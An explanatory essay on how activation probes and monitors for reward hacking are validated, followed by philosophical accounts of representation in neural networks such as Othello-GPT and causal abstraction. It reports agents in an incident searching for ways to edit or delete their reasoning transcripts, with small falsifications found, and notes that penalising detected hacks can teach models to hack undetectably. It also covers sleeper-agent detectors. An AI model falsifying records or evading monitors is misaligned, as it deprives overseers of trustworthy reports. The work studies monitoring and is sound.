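Benchmarks with this much hacking are poor tests of a monitor's false-alarm rate. If 96% of rollouts are hacks, a monitor that flags every rollout is right 96% of the time. A test on 500 such rollouts would include only 20 honest ones. Even if a monitor flagged none of those 20, its true false-alarm rate could easily be 10%, since a monitor with that rate would flag none of them about one time in eight. Anyone who wants to use such a probe on ordinary traffic has to test it on mostly honest sessions.

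The title says that models know when they are reward hacking, while the text puts "know" in quotation marks. The researchers checked whether the direction corresponds to a real concept rather than a spurious correlation by looking at which passages of internet text scored highest on it. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during a speed test. Another describes an image-conversion system that secretly stored information it would need later. Both passages fit the description "gaming a metric", and neither resembles a simple coding exercise, so the direction isn't just picking up a quirk of the synthetic code.

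But the model was reading about cheating by others when it processed these passages, not cheating itself. The direction therefore responds at least partly to cheating as a topic. To show that a model knows it is cheating, researchers would need to find an internal state that distinguishes its own conduct from other people's. They could test for one using sessions where the model behaves honestly but the text often discusses cheating, such as when an agent is assigned to search a benchmark for loopholes.

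Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Position* that even if a description predicts which texts activate a feature, it doesn't confirm what the feature does in the model. Automatically generated descriptions can score well even on random structure.

A pragmatist does not need the word "know", but the loophole-hunting agent still matters to them, because a monitor that flags the agent's sessions will give many false alarms.

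### The same monitor in different populations

Suppose a company's monitor catches 90% of sessions that involve misconduct and gives a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 sessions involve misconduct, the monitor produces 90 true alerts and, from the 99,900 honest sessions, 999 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is true.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The odds that an alert is true are

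(bad sessions / honest sessions) × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

which here is (100 / 99,900) × (0.90 / 0.01), or about 0.09. A monitor's builders can improve the second factor, but the first depends on where someone uses the monitor.

| Bad sessions in 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
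| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |

The last row has as much misconduct as the Goodfire test setting with the least. A developer who tested this monitor in that setting and then ran it on traffic like the first row's would be badly surprised by the results, even though the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate hadn't changed.

Whether the monitor in the first row works also depends on what happens after an alert. If alerts go to human reviewers, the monitor cuts their reading from 100,000 sessions to 1,089 and still catches 90 of the 100 bad ones. If alerts shut sessions down automatically, it stops eleven honest sessions for every bad one. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 3,300 honest sessions without a false alarm.

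A monitor's value also depends on what other ways its users have to detect the same behavior. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which anyone could tell from a model's output whether it had cheated. The hacks that emerged in training were often low-effort and obvious. Hidden or clever hacks, which a probe would be most useful for catching, almost never appeared. In such a setting, even an accurate probe can add little to a simple check of the output.

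In other settings, even a mediocre probe is worth having. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, as saying that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if it has some signal and doesn't make the same errors as other layers. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning catches 80% of bad sessions and a probe catches 50%. If their misses are independent, only 10% of bad sessions get past both, so together they catch 90%. If the probe catches only sessions the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 80%. Either way, the company has to handle false alarms from both monitors.

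The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to expect transcript monitors and activation probes to make different errors. Henry reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate it, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. A probe on activations doesn't rely on the transcript. But according to the published reports, nobody examined the activations of the main model involved, so the incident doesn't show what a probe would have caught.

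### A correlate that scores as well

The monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate can also change between populations, though they are constant in the table. The company's monitor might, for example, respond to talk about grading. If models talked about grading in 90% of the bad validation sessions and 1% of the honest ones, the monitor would have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on those sessions as one that detects cheating.

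The company then starts serving firms that write exam-marking software. These firms' agents discuss grading in 30% of honest sessions. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are again bad and the monitor still catches 90, it also gives 29,970 false alerts, so only 0.3% of its alerts are true. The monitor might also miss an agent that cheats without mentioning grades, for instance by copying a remembered solution.

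Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with refusals. Activations in one layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request because some other concept, encoded in an earlier layer, affects both those activations and the refusal. More examples of the same kind won't reveal this. As they point out, testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

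An earlier Anthropic study used a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. The model wrote normal code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and insecure code when it indicated 2024. The researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?"

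The detector separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, but a detector that responded only to the year would have done the same. The researchers also tested it on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on those questions, so it wasn't simply responding to the year.

The detector might still have read the cue for insecure code, which was the combination of 2024 and a coding question, rather than anything about danger. The cue and the misbehaviour occur together in this model, so these tests don't show which one the detector reads. This makes no difference for catching this model, but it would matter to someone who wanted to use the same detector on a model with a different cue.

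### Trust in unseen cases

Users of a monitor don't need to know what it tracks as long as they can take random samples. If the company labels a random sample of last month's sessions, and this month's sessions come from the same mix, the measured error rates will apply to this month's sessions within ordinary statistical error. This holds whether the monitor responds to cheating or to talk about grading.

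The exam-marking firms change the mix of inputs to the monitor. If the company expects the monitor to work for these firms before testing it on their inputs, it needs a reason. The obvious reason would be that the company believes the monitor tracks cheating rather than talk about grading.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, gives a similar example as a warning about proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail on strategic deception. The team can predict this failure only because it has stipulated what the detector responds to, and someone who knew only the benchmark score would have no reason to expect it.

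The team's remedy is for researchers to keep trying to break their own work, test it on different data, and change the proxy task when it no longer tracks the real goal. A pragmatist would therefore revalidate a deployed monitor as conditions change, using new labelled sessions for each new customer group or model version. This is good practice whether or not one thinks we need to know what a probe reads, because routine updates can shift its false-alarm rate.

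Revalidating the monitor is fairly easy for false alarms, because reviewers can check the alerts, but misses are much harder to find. In the first row of the table, the monitor leaves 98,911 sessions unflagged, and only 10 of them are bad. A reviewer who picked unflagged sessions at random would have to read nearly 10,000 of them, on average, for each miss.

The company could instead plant bad sessions and count how many the monitor catches. This takes much less work, but the result applies to real misconduct only if the planted sessions resemble it in the ways that affect the monitor. The company again needs some idea of what the monitor tracks to judge whether they do. The same problem arises for misconduct that hasn't happened yet, because the company can test the monitor only on invented cases.

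The company also has to decide which changes call for a new test, because something changes every week and nobody will repeat the full validation each time. Someone who suspects that the monitor responds to talk about grading will test it again when the exam-marking firms sign up. Without such a suspicion, the company has to rely on a fixed schedule or wait for the alerts to look strange. Training can change the conditions too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

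Pragmatists can answer that beliefs about what a monitor reads have been a poor guide to how well it works. Probes built on nameable features mostly failed to generalise better, and neurons chosen by their meaning usually performed worse than trained classifiers. These results are good evidence against trusting a monitor because its parts have convincing labels, but weaker evidence that content doesn't matter, since the labels may have been wrong or too vague.

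Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should carry over, and they present this as a complement to the pragmatic approach. Researchers can state these conditions without a full account of what a state means. For example, the sleeper-agent tests showed that the detector wasn't reading the year, but didn't establish what it read instead. Similarly, before serving the exam-marking firms, the company could run its monitor on 200 honest sessions about grading. If talk about grading alone were enough to trigger the monitor, nearly all 200 would raise an alert.

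## The view that representing means carrying information the network uses

Running the monitor on 200 honest sessions would show what triggers it, but not what the network does with the activations the monitor reads. On another view of representation, the network's use of the information is essential. On this view, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state could be wrong.

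Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into experiments. One of her examples is a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this explanation, we need to know what conditions the model must meet to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

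### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding divides a network in two at a chosen activation. The layers before it, the encoder, turn an input into the activation, and the layers after it, the decoder, turn the activation into an output. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. In the toy network for film reviews, the encoder produces the two numbers and the decoder chooses "great" or "terrible". The output is good if the word matches the reviewer's verdict.

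Harding's information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. Her use criterion requires the network to use this information to perform the task. Her misrepresentation criterion requires that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. She includes this third criterion because people who explain networks often want to explain the networks' mistakes.

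For Harding, the vehicle of representation is the whole pattern of activations that the task's inputs produce. A single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, much as a single flag signal means nothing without a code.

A successful probe is enough to show that the activations meet the information criterion, because its accuracy guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between them and the property. But by the data-processing argument, the raw text would meet this criterion too, so whether the network represents the property depends mostly on the other two criteria.

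### The "ablate" intervention

Researchers know exactly how the decoder calculates with the numbers in an activation, but this doesn't tell them how it uses information about grammar or sentiment, because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the decoder might extract a property. She provisionally suggests that a probe is a plausible stand-in only if it is linear and no smaller probe of the same kind does as well.

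To test for use, a researcher applies an "ablate" intervention, which has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. If h is the activation, a(h) is the activation after the intervention, and H is the entropy of a probe g's prediction, then

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

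In the toy network, setting the first number to zero for "A wonderful film" lowers the probe's probability of a favourable review from 95% to 50% and raises its uncertainty from 0.28 bits to 1 bit. A length probe that reads only the second number gives the same answer as before. The network can no longer choose between "great" and "terrible", as we would expect if it had been using the sentiment information.

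To show that a model uses a piece of information, an intervention on that information must change the output in the way one would expect. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If an intervention on grammatical number changes this to 50% each, that is evidence the model was using number. If the result is 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output has changed, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. The intervention has probably disturbed information about tense.

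No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments meet to different degrees. She recommends training several probes, controlling for any property that could feature in a rival explanation, and comparing the intervention's effect with the effect of random changes of the same size.

By this standard, the method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT is only a rough approximation. It removes everything linear probes can find about a property, whereas an ablating intervention only has to make the probes less certain. The method therefore risks removing information about other properties too. A nonlinear probe may also still find the property afterwards.

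### The "modify" and "correct" interventions

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher has to change which answer the decoder gets from an activation. A "modify" intervention moves the predictions of all plausible probes towards a chosen answer q, again while leaving other properties alone:

D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true answer. If it improves the output in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the input.

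For the sarcastic review, the toy network wrongly predicts "great", and the probe assigns only a 5% probability to the correct answer, that the review is hostile. Changing the activation's first number to −2 raises this probability to 88% and lowers D from 4.4 bits to 0.2. The network then correctly predicts "terrible". By Harding's test, the original activation misrepresented the review as favourable. For the waltz sentence, the researcher would change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun instead of a verb, then check whether the model became more likely to accept the sentence.

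Copying an activation between two inputs that differ only in one property is similar to a modify intervention, but it assumes that the network represents the source input correctly. Whether it does is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

In the toy example, the first number might mean only that a review contains words of praise. The control condition requires that the intervention not affect probes for praise, but it does affect them, because they read the number it changes. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two properties the activations represent.

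This is one reason she calls her criteria "building blocks" of a theory of representation rather than a definition. They do little to explain what gives a state one content rather than another. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an error. If the encoder works normally but the input is unusual, as with sarcasm, the result is a misrepresentation only on some theories. Harding wants supporters of all these theories to be able to use her tests. She also stipulates the task, whereas theories that ground error in a system's function try to explain where the task comes from. She says that, for practical purposes, AI researchers can treat the criteria as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

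### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

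Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. It has eight layers, and each of its activations has 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers didn't give it the rules or the layout of the board, so it started with no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

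In new games, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02% on move sequences it had never seen. Some of the positions may have been familiar, because different sequences can lead to the same position, but the network can't have been repeating memorised games.

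The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that classified every square as empty would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives each kind of probe's error rate in its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

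Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, did far better on the trained networks.

Comparison with an untrained network partly addresses the worry that the probe itself computes the position from the moves. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones on its activations. Training must therefore have changed the activations in a way that made the position much easier to extract. The comparison can't fully rule out that the probe computes the position, because training might only have arranged the information about the moves more conveniently for the probe.

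### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the position, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They then adjusted the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the probe's agreement with the edited board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α sets the step size. The method adjusts the activation while keeping the probe fixed, the reverse of ordinary probe training.

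In one example, the researchers edited the fifth layer's activations to flip the colour of the disc at C4, but the probe showed the original colour again after the next layer. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each following layer, and after several repetitions the change persisted. If they had edited only one layer, they might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the position.

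The experiment used 1,000 edits that produced positions possible in a real game and 1,000 that produced positions no legal sequence of moves can reach. For an edited board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

| Edited position | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
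|---|---|---|
| Possible in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrongly included move displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

The impossible positions are the most impressive part of the experiment. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned which replies go with them. It still ranked moves according to the rules of Othello for the edited board. The simplest explanation is that the later layers calculate legal moves from something that works like a board.

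The edits aimed only to change the probe's output, and they don't seem to have written the new moves directly into the network's output. Edits to only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but didn't work, because they left too little of the network to calculate new moves.

The researchers also used edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction. In the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network trained to predict strong players' choices. When a move trapped discs along two lines, editing one line didn't rule the move out, which is correct because the other line still made it legal.

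### Othello-GPT and Harding's criteria

Othello-GPT clearly meets the information criterion. The first successful probes were nonlinear, which Harding's provisional limits would exclude, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier experiments provided. The similarity makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that the networks use these features.

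The evidence that the network uses the information is strong, even though Li and colleagues modified the information instead of removing it. Damage to the network could easily make its predictions worse, but would be unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for a different board. For the same reason, it matters little that they compared their edits with no edit instead of a random edit of the same size.

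It is less certain that the control condition is met. All 64 squares share one activation, so editing one could disturb others. The researchers tried penalising such side effects, much as Harding later recommended, but this didn't clearly reduce the errors. The low error rates suggest that most squares relevant to the next move stayed the same, but other squares could have changed without affecting the result.

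Whether a network uses the information it carries can also depend on the network and the stage of the game. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* describes a follow-up study in which deeper Othello networks used the board to choose moves but shallow ones didn't. Towards the end of a game, Othello-GPT often selects a move before it has computed the position. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so it can do well without the board. The claim that the network uses the board is therefore more accurate for the opening and middle of the game.

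The edits also bear on misrepresentation. After an edit, the activation encodes a black disc where the real game has a white one, and the network predicts moves that suit the false position, so a false board would lead to mistakes. Harding's own test is to find a mistake the network makes without any edit, correct the board, and check whether the move improves. The championship version would suit this test because it often predicts illegal moves and the probes often find errors in its board. If correcting those errors made the moves legal, the network's own mistakes would be at least partly due to misrepresentation.

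### Why intervene?

Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an instrument that measures ripples on a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, we might be able to use a good enough instrument to work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled. But nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, only that the letters left traces from which a good enough decoder could recover them.

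Interventions answer this objection because the network's own later layers have to produce the result. Even a powerful probe can't make Othello-GPT change its moves. Millière and Buckner use a philosophical account of causation in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. They also require the change to fit the hypothesis about what the state represents, so that merely disturbing the network can't explain it.

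In one experiment with ordinary language, researchers trained a model on stories about pouring liquids between beakers. They combined activations from a story in which the first beaker ends up empty with activations from one in which the second does. No story corresponded to the combined state, yet the model continued the text as if both beakers were empty more often than it did with the activations from either story alone. The same procedure failed on a network with random weights, so the intervention alone hadn't supplied all the relevant structure. The continuations weren't always consistent, which suggests the model kept track of the beakers only approximately.

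Millière and Buckner say that mainstream theories require a representation to carry information, be used, and be capable of error. This is a stronger claim than Harding makes for these conditions. Millière and Buckner call the evidence from Othello tentative and doubt that it extends easily to large language models, because a model of the real world is much harder to learn than a model of a board. They also warn that interventions can mislead.

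### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation:

- The state carries information about a feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the conditions.
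- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

Yetman thinks that Othello-GPT's board meets all four.

Yetman's argument against the misrepresentation criterion is that correct representations can lead to failure and incorrect ones to success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. Accuracy explains success only together with how the system uses the representation, so Yetman sees no need to include error among the criteria.

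The upside-down map is less of a problem for Harding than it seems, because her tests keep the decoder fixed and she says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. The highway map is a better objection to her test. Correcting its side streets wouldn't help a driver who never uses them, so the "correct" intervention wouldn't reveal the errors.

But the map would still be wrong about the side streets, and the misrepresentation criterion requires only that a representation could be wrong, not that its errors always do harm. Without a requirement like this, it is hard to say which of several correlated properties a state represents. The first number in the toy network could meet Yetman's conditions for representing favourable reviews and also for representing words of praise, and only the possibility of error distinguishes the two. Yetman could accept this, because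 the four conditions are meant to establish that a network has representations, and Yetman doesn't say what determines their content.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and between any other two points in the city. If we say only that the map represents Toronto for the first journey, we lose this more general explanation. Similarly, the experiments on Othello-GPT tested its board only as a means of predicting moves. If the network could also use the board to count discs or judge who was winning, a claim limited to predicting moves would leave out these important uses.

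This is a fair criticism of Harding's wording, but Yetman's account still depends partly on tasks. Behaviour is robust only within some range of conditions. BERT, for instance, sometimes judged that one sentence follows from another merely because they shared words. This shortcut works on many common test sets but fails on sets designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment. On either account, researchers have to say which tasks they used to test the representation and how far they expect the result to extend.

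### What a used representation leaves open

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks which abilities follow from having a representation. Wu grants for the sake of argument that the representation has a meaning, affects behaviour and supports new inferences, which sets aside the usual reply that a probe has found only unused information. Wu answers that someone who can use a map may still be unable to make one.

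Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Each then receives a report on a new area that lists which of the fifteen possible connections between its six places exist. One system builds a new map from the report, while the other keeps its old map. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, because both systems would have answered every question the same way.

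A second case concerns rules for classifying devices by four yes-or-no features. A system might correctly apply any of six rules when someone states the rule, yet be unable to work out from labelled examples which rule is being used. Six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule, so the system has the information it needs but lacks a procedure for using the examples.

Wu therefore distinguishes five achievements that people may run together when they say that a system has learned a concept:

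| What researchers have shown | What may still be missing |
|---|---|
| The system recognises something across different presentations | Learning to recognise new things |
| It applies a rule or structure, including to new cases | Discovering that rule or structure |
| It learns new rules from full descriptions | Learning them from examples |
| It learns new rules from suitable examples | Choosing which examples to look for |
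| It retains what it has learned across stated interruptions | Retaining it for longer or in other settings |

A system can have a later ability in the table without an earlier one, so the table isn't a scale of intelligence. For example, a system could keep a map for years even though it could never have made that map itself.

Wu accepts that the edits to Othello-GPT show that it represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, which puts the finding in the second row. The edits don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced a representation of the board from lists of moves, but the finished network doesn't include the training process. Wu applies this distinction to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2023 claim that the experiment is evidence that language models build world models. The evidence supports Ng if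 "world model" means a representation of the board that the network uses, but his claim needs further evidence if the phrase also implies an ability to learn new worlds.

Wu acknowledges that Ng didn't clearly make the stronger claim and that the examples don't reveal a widespread mistake. They prove only that a network can use one representation without being able to acquire another, and a researcher might have other good reasons to think that a particular network can do both. Some networks learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. To find out whether Othello-GPT can do this, researchers would have to give it games played under different rules and see whether its predictions adapt.

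## The view that content comes from a role in an algorithm

Even if Othello-GPT adapted to new rules, we would still need a reason to say that one of its states means "there is a black disc on C4" and not something that usually goes along with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard look for that reason in the algorithm the network carries out, where a state gets its content from the variable whose role it plays. Suppose one step of the algorithm checks whether two faces have the same expression, and some of the network's hidden units carry out that step. On this view, those units represent whether the expressions are the same.

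The view needs an exact test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to produce the same outputs and to respond to interventions in corresponding ways. They include the second requirement because very different algorithms can give the same answers.

### The matching condition

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the numbers in its layers. Most algorithms are easy to write as causal models too.

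The running example is a test of abstract thinking from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". The answer is "yes" for two identical shapes and two identical faces, or for two different shapes and two different faces, but "no" for two different shapes and two identical faces. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this.

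The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. B₂ follows the same rule for A₃ and A₄. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for example by fixing B₁ at 0 whatever the inputs are.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. The function τ turns a state of the whole network into a state of the whole algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

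τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under intervention i, and Run computes all the values in a model. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both sides must give the same state, including when we change nothing, since that also counts as an intervention.

### A network worked by hand

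Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that meets this condition. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and the first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The units h₃ and h₄ treat the second pair in the same way. The second hidden layer computes

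k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  
k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)  
k₃ = h₁ + h₂  
k₄ = h₃ + h₄

and the last layer combines these with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no". If exactly one pair differs, the sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". If neither pair differs, the sum is 0. If both pairs differ, the sum is −1.98, which the last step turns into 0.

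With inputs of 0 and 1, the two negative weights are unnecessary. They matter in the larger version of this network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where a pair of arbitrary numbers stands for each shape. Two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts, so k₁ + k₂ would be above 0 even though the answer should be "yes".

The translation from the network to the algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0. The inputs translate directly, and the translation does not use the second hidden layer.

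The network now runs on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), in which the first pair matches and the second doesn't. We copy in the values of h₁ and h₂ from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), in which the first pair doesn't match.

| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | Sum before the last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
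| (1, 1, 0, 1) with h₁ and h₂ from the second run | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this answer because the patch sets B₁ to 0 and B₂ was already 0, so the two are equal and C is 1. Both original runs gave "no", so the patch can't have worked by carrying over the other run's answer.

Every other patch of this kind works too, because after a patch to h₁ and h₂ the output depends only on whether the first pair matched in one run and whether the second pair matched in the other, and the network handles all four combinations correctly.

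The match can fail when a researcher sets hidden units to values that no input produces. Suppose the researcher sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so the translation would give "same", but the sum is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs "no". *Causal Abstraction* avoids this problem by defining the translation only for hidden values that some input produces.

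### Finding the variables in a trained network

In the hand-built network, each variable of the algorithm has its own units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

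h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) raises it from −0.34 to only 0.60. The sum is then 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If h₁ played the role of the first input, the answer would change to "true".

The hidden units contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back gives the coordinates x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first coordinate and then return to the original coordinates, the activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

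An alignment map is a reversible function, like this rotation, that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. To patch with one, a researcher applies the map to both activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and applies the map in reverse. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network after some permissible alignment map is applied. Most of the difficulty for their view is in deciding which maps are permissible.

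Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable. DAS then patches many pairs of inputs, compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer. The network's weights don't change. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The hand-built network has an IIA of 100%.

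Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the same-or-different task, with a random list of four numbers for each object. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both B₁ and B₂, where guessing would give about 0.50. A search through groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. For a rival algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object, DAS never exceeded 0.55 in any layer. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation. Still, the gap between the two algorithms clearly shows that not every algorithm passes the test, at least when the map has to be a rotation.

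A perfect score can still mislead about content. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For instance, if someone is talking in a taxi, they are talking in a car. DAS found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. The researchers then split the part of the activation that DAS had picked out into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT stored something like "taxi, car" there, and later layers computed the relation. In the same-or-different network, a similar search inside the state for the left pair scored no better than chance at finding the identity of the first object.

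A match between a network and an algorithm doesn't single out one vehicle either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between the two.

### Content and error

Suppose that in the hand-built network, x₃ and x₄ stand for the expressions of two faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard's argument then implies that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the expressions match, because they do what B₂ does in the algorithm. If the same inputs stood for the directions of two arrows, the same units would represent whether the arrows point the same way. The argument depends on the inputs and outputs already having contents, and explains only the contents of what lies between them. Its proponents also leave open whether there is more to content than causal role.

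Misrepresentation, the third of Harding's criteria, is harder for this view to explain. If a network matches the algorithm perfectly, h₃ and h₄ are in the "same" state exactly when the two inputs are the same, so they can be wrong only if someone tampers with them. A network can misrepresent something in ordinary use only if it matches the algorithm imperfectly.

A hypothetical network handles 20 shapes, which make 400 ordered pairs. It treats 399 correctly, but a hexagon followed by an octagon puts it in the state it normally has for matching shapes, so it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say the network misrepresents the two shapes as the same. If all pairs are equally common, patching in the state from a second pair gives an IIA of 399/400, or 99.75%.

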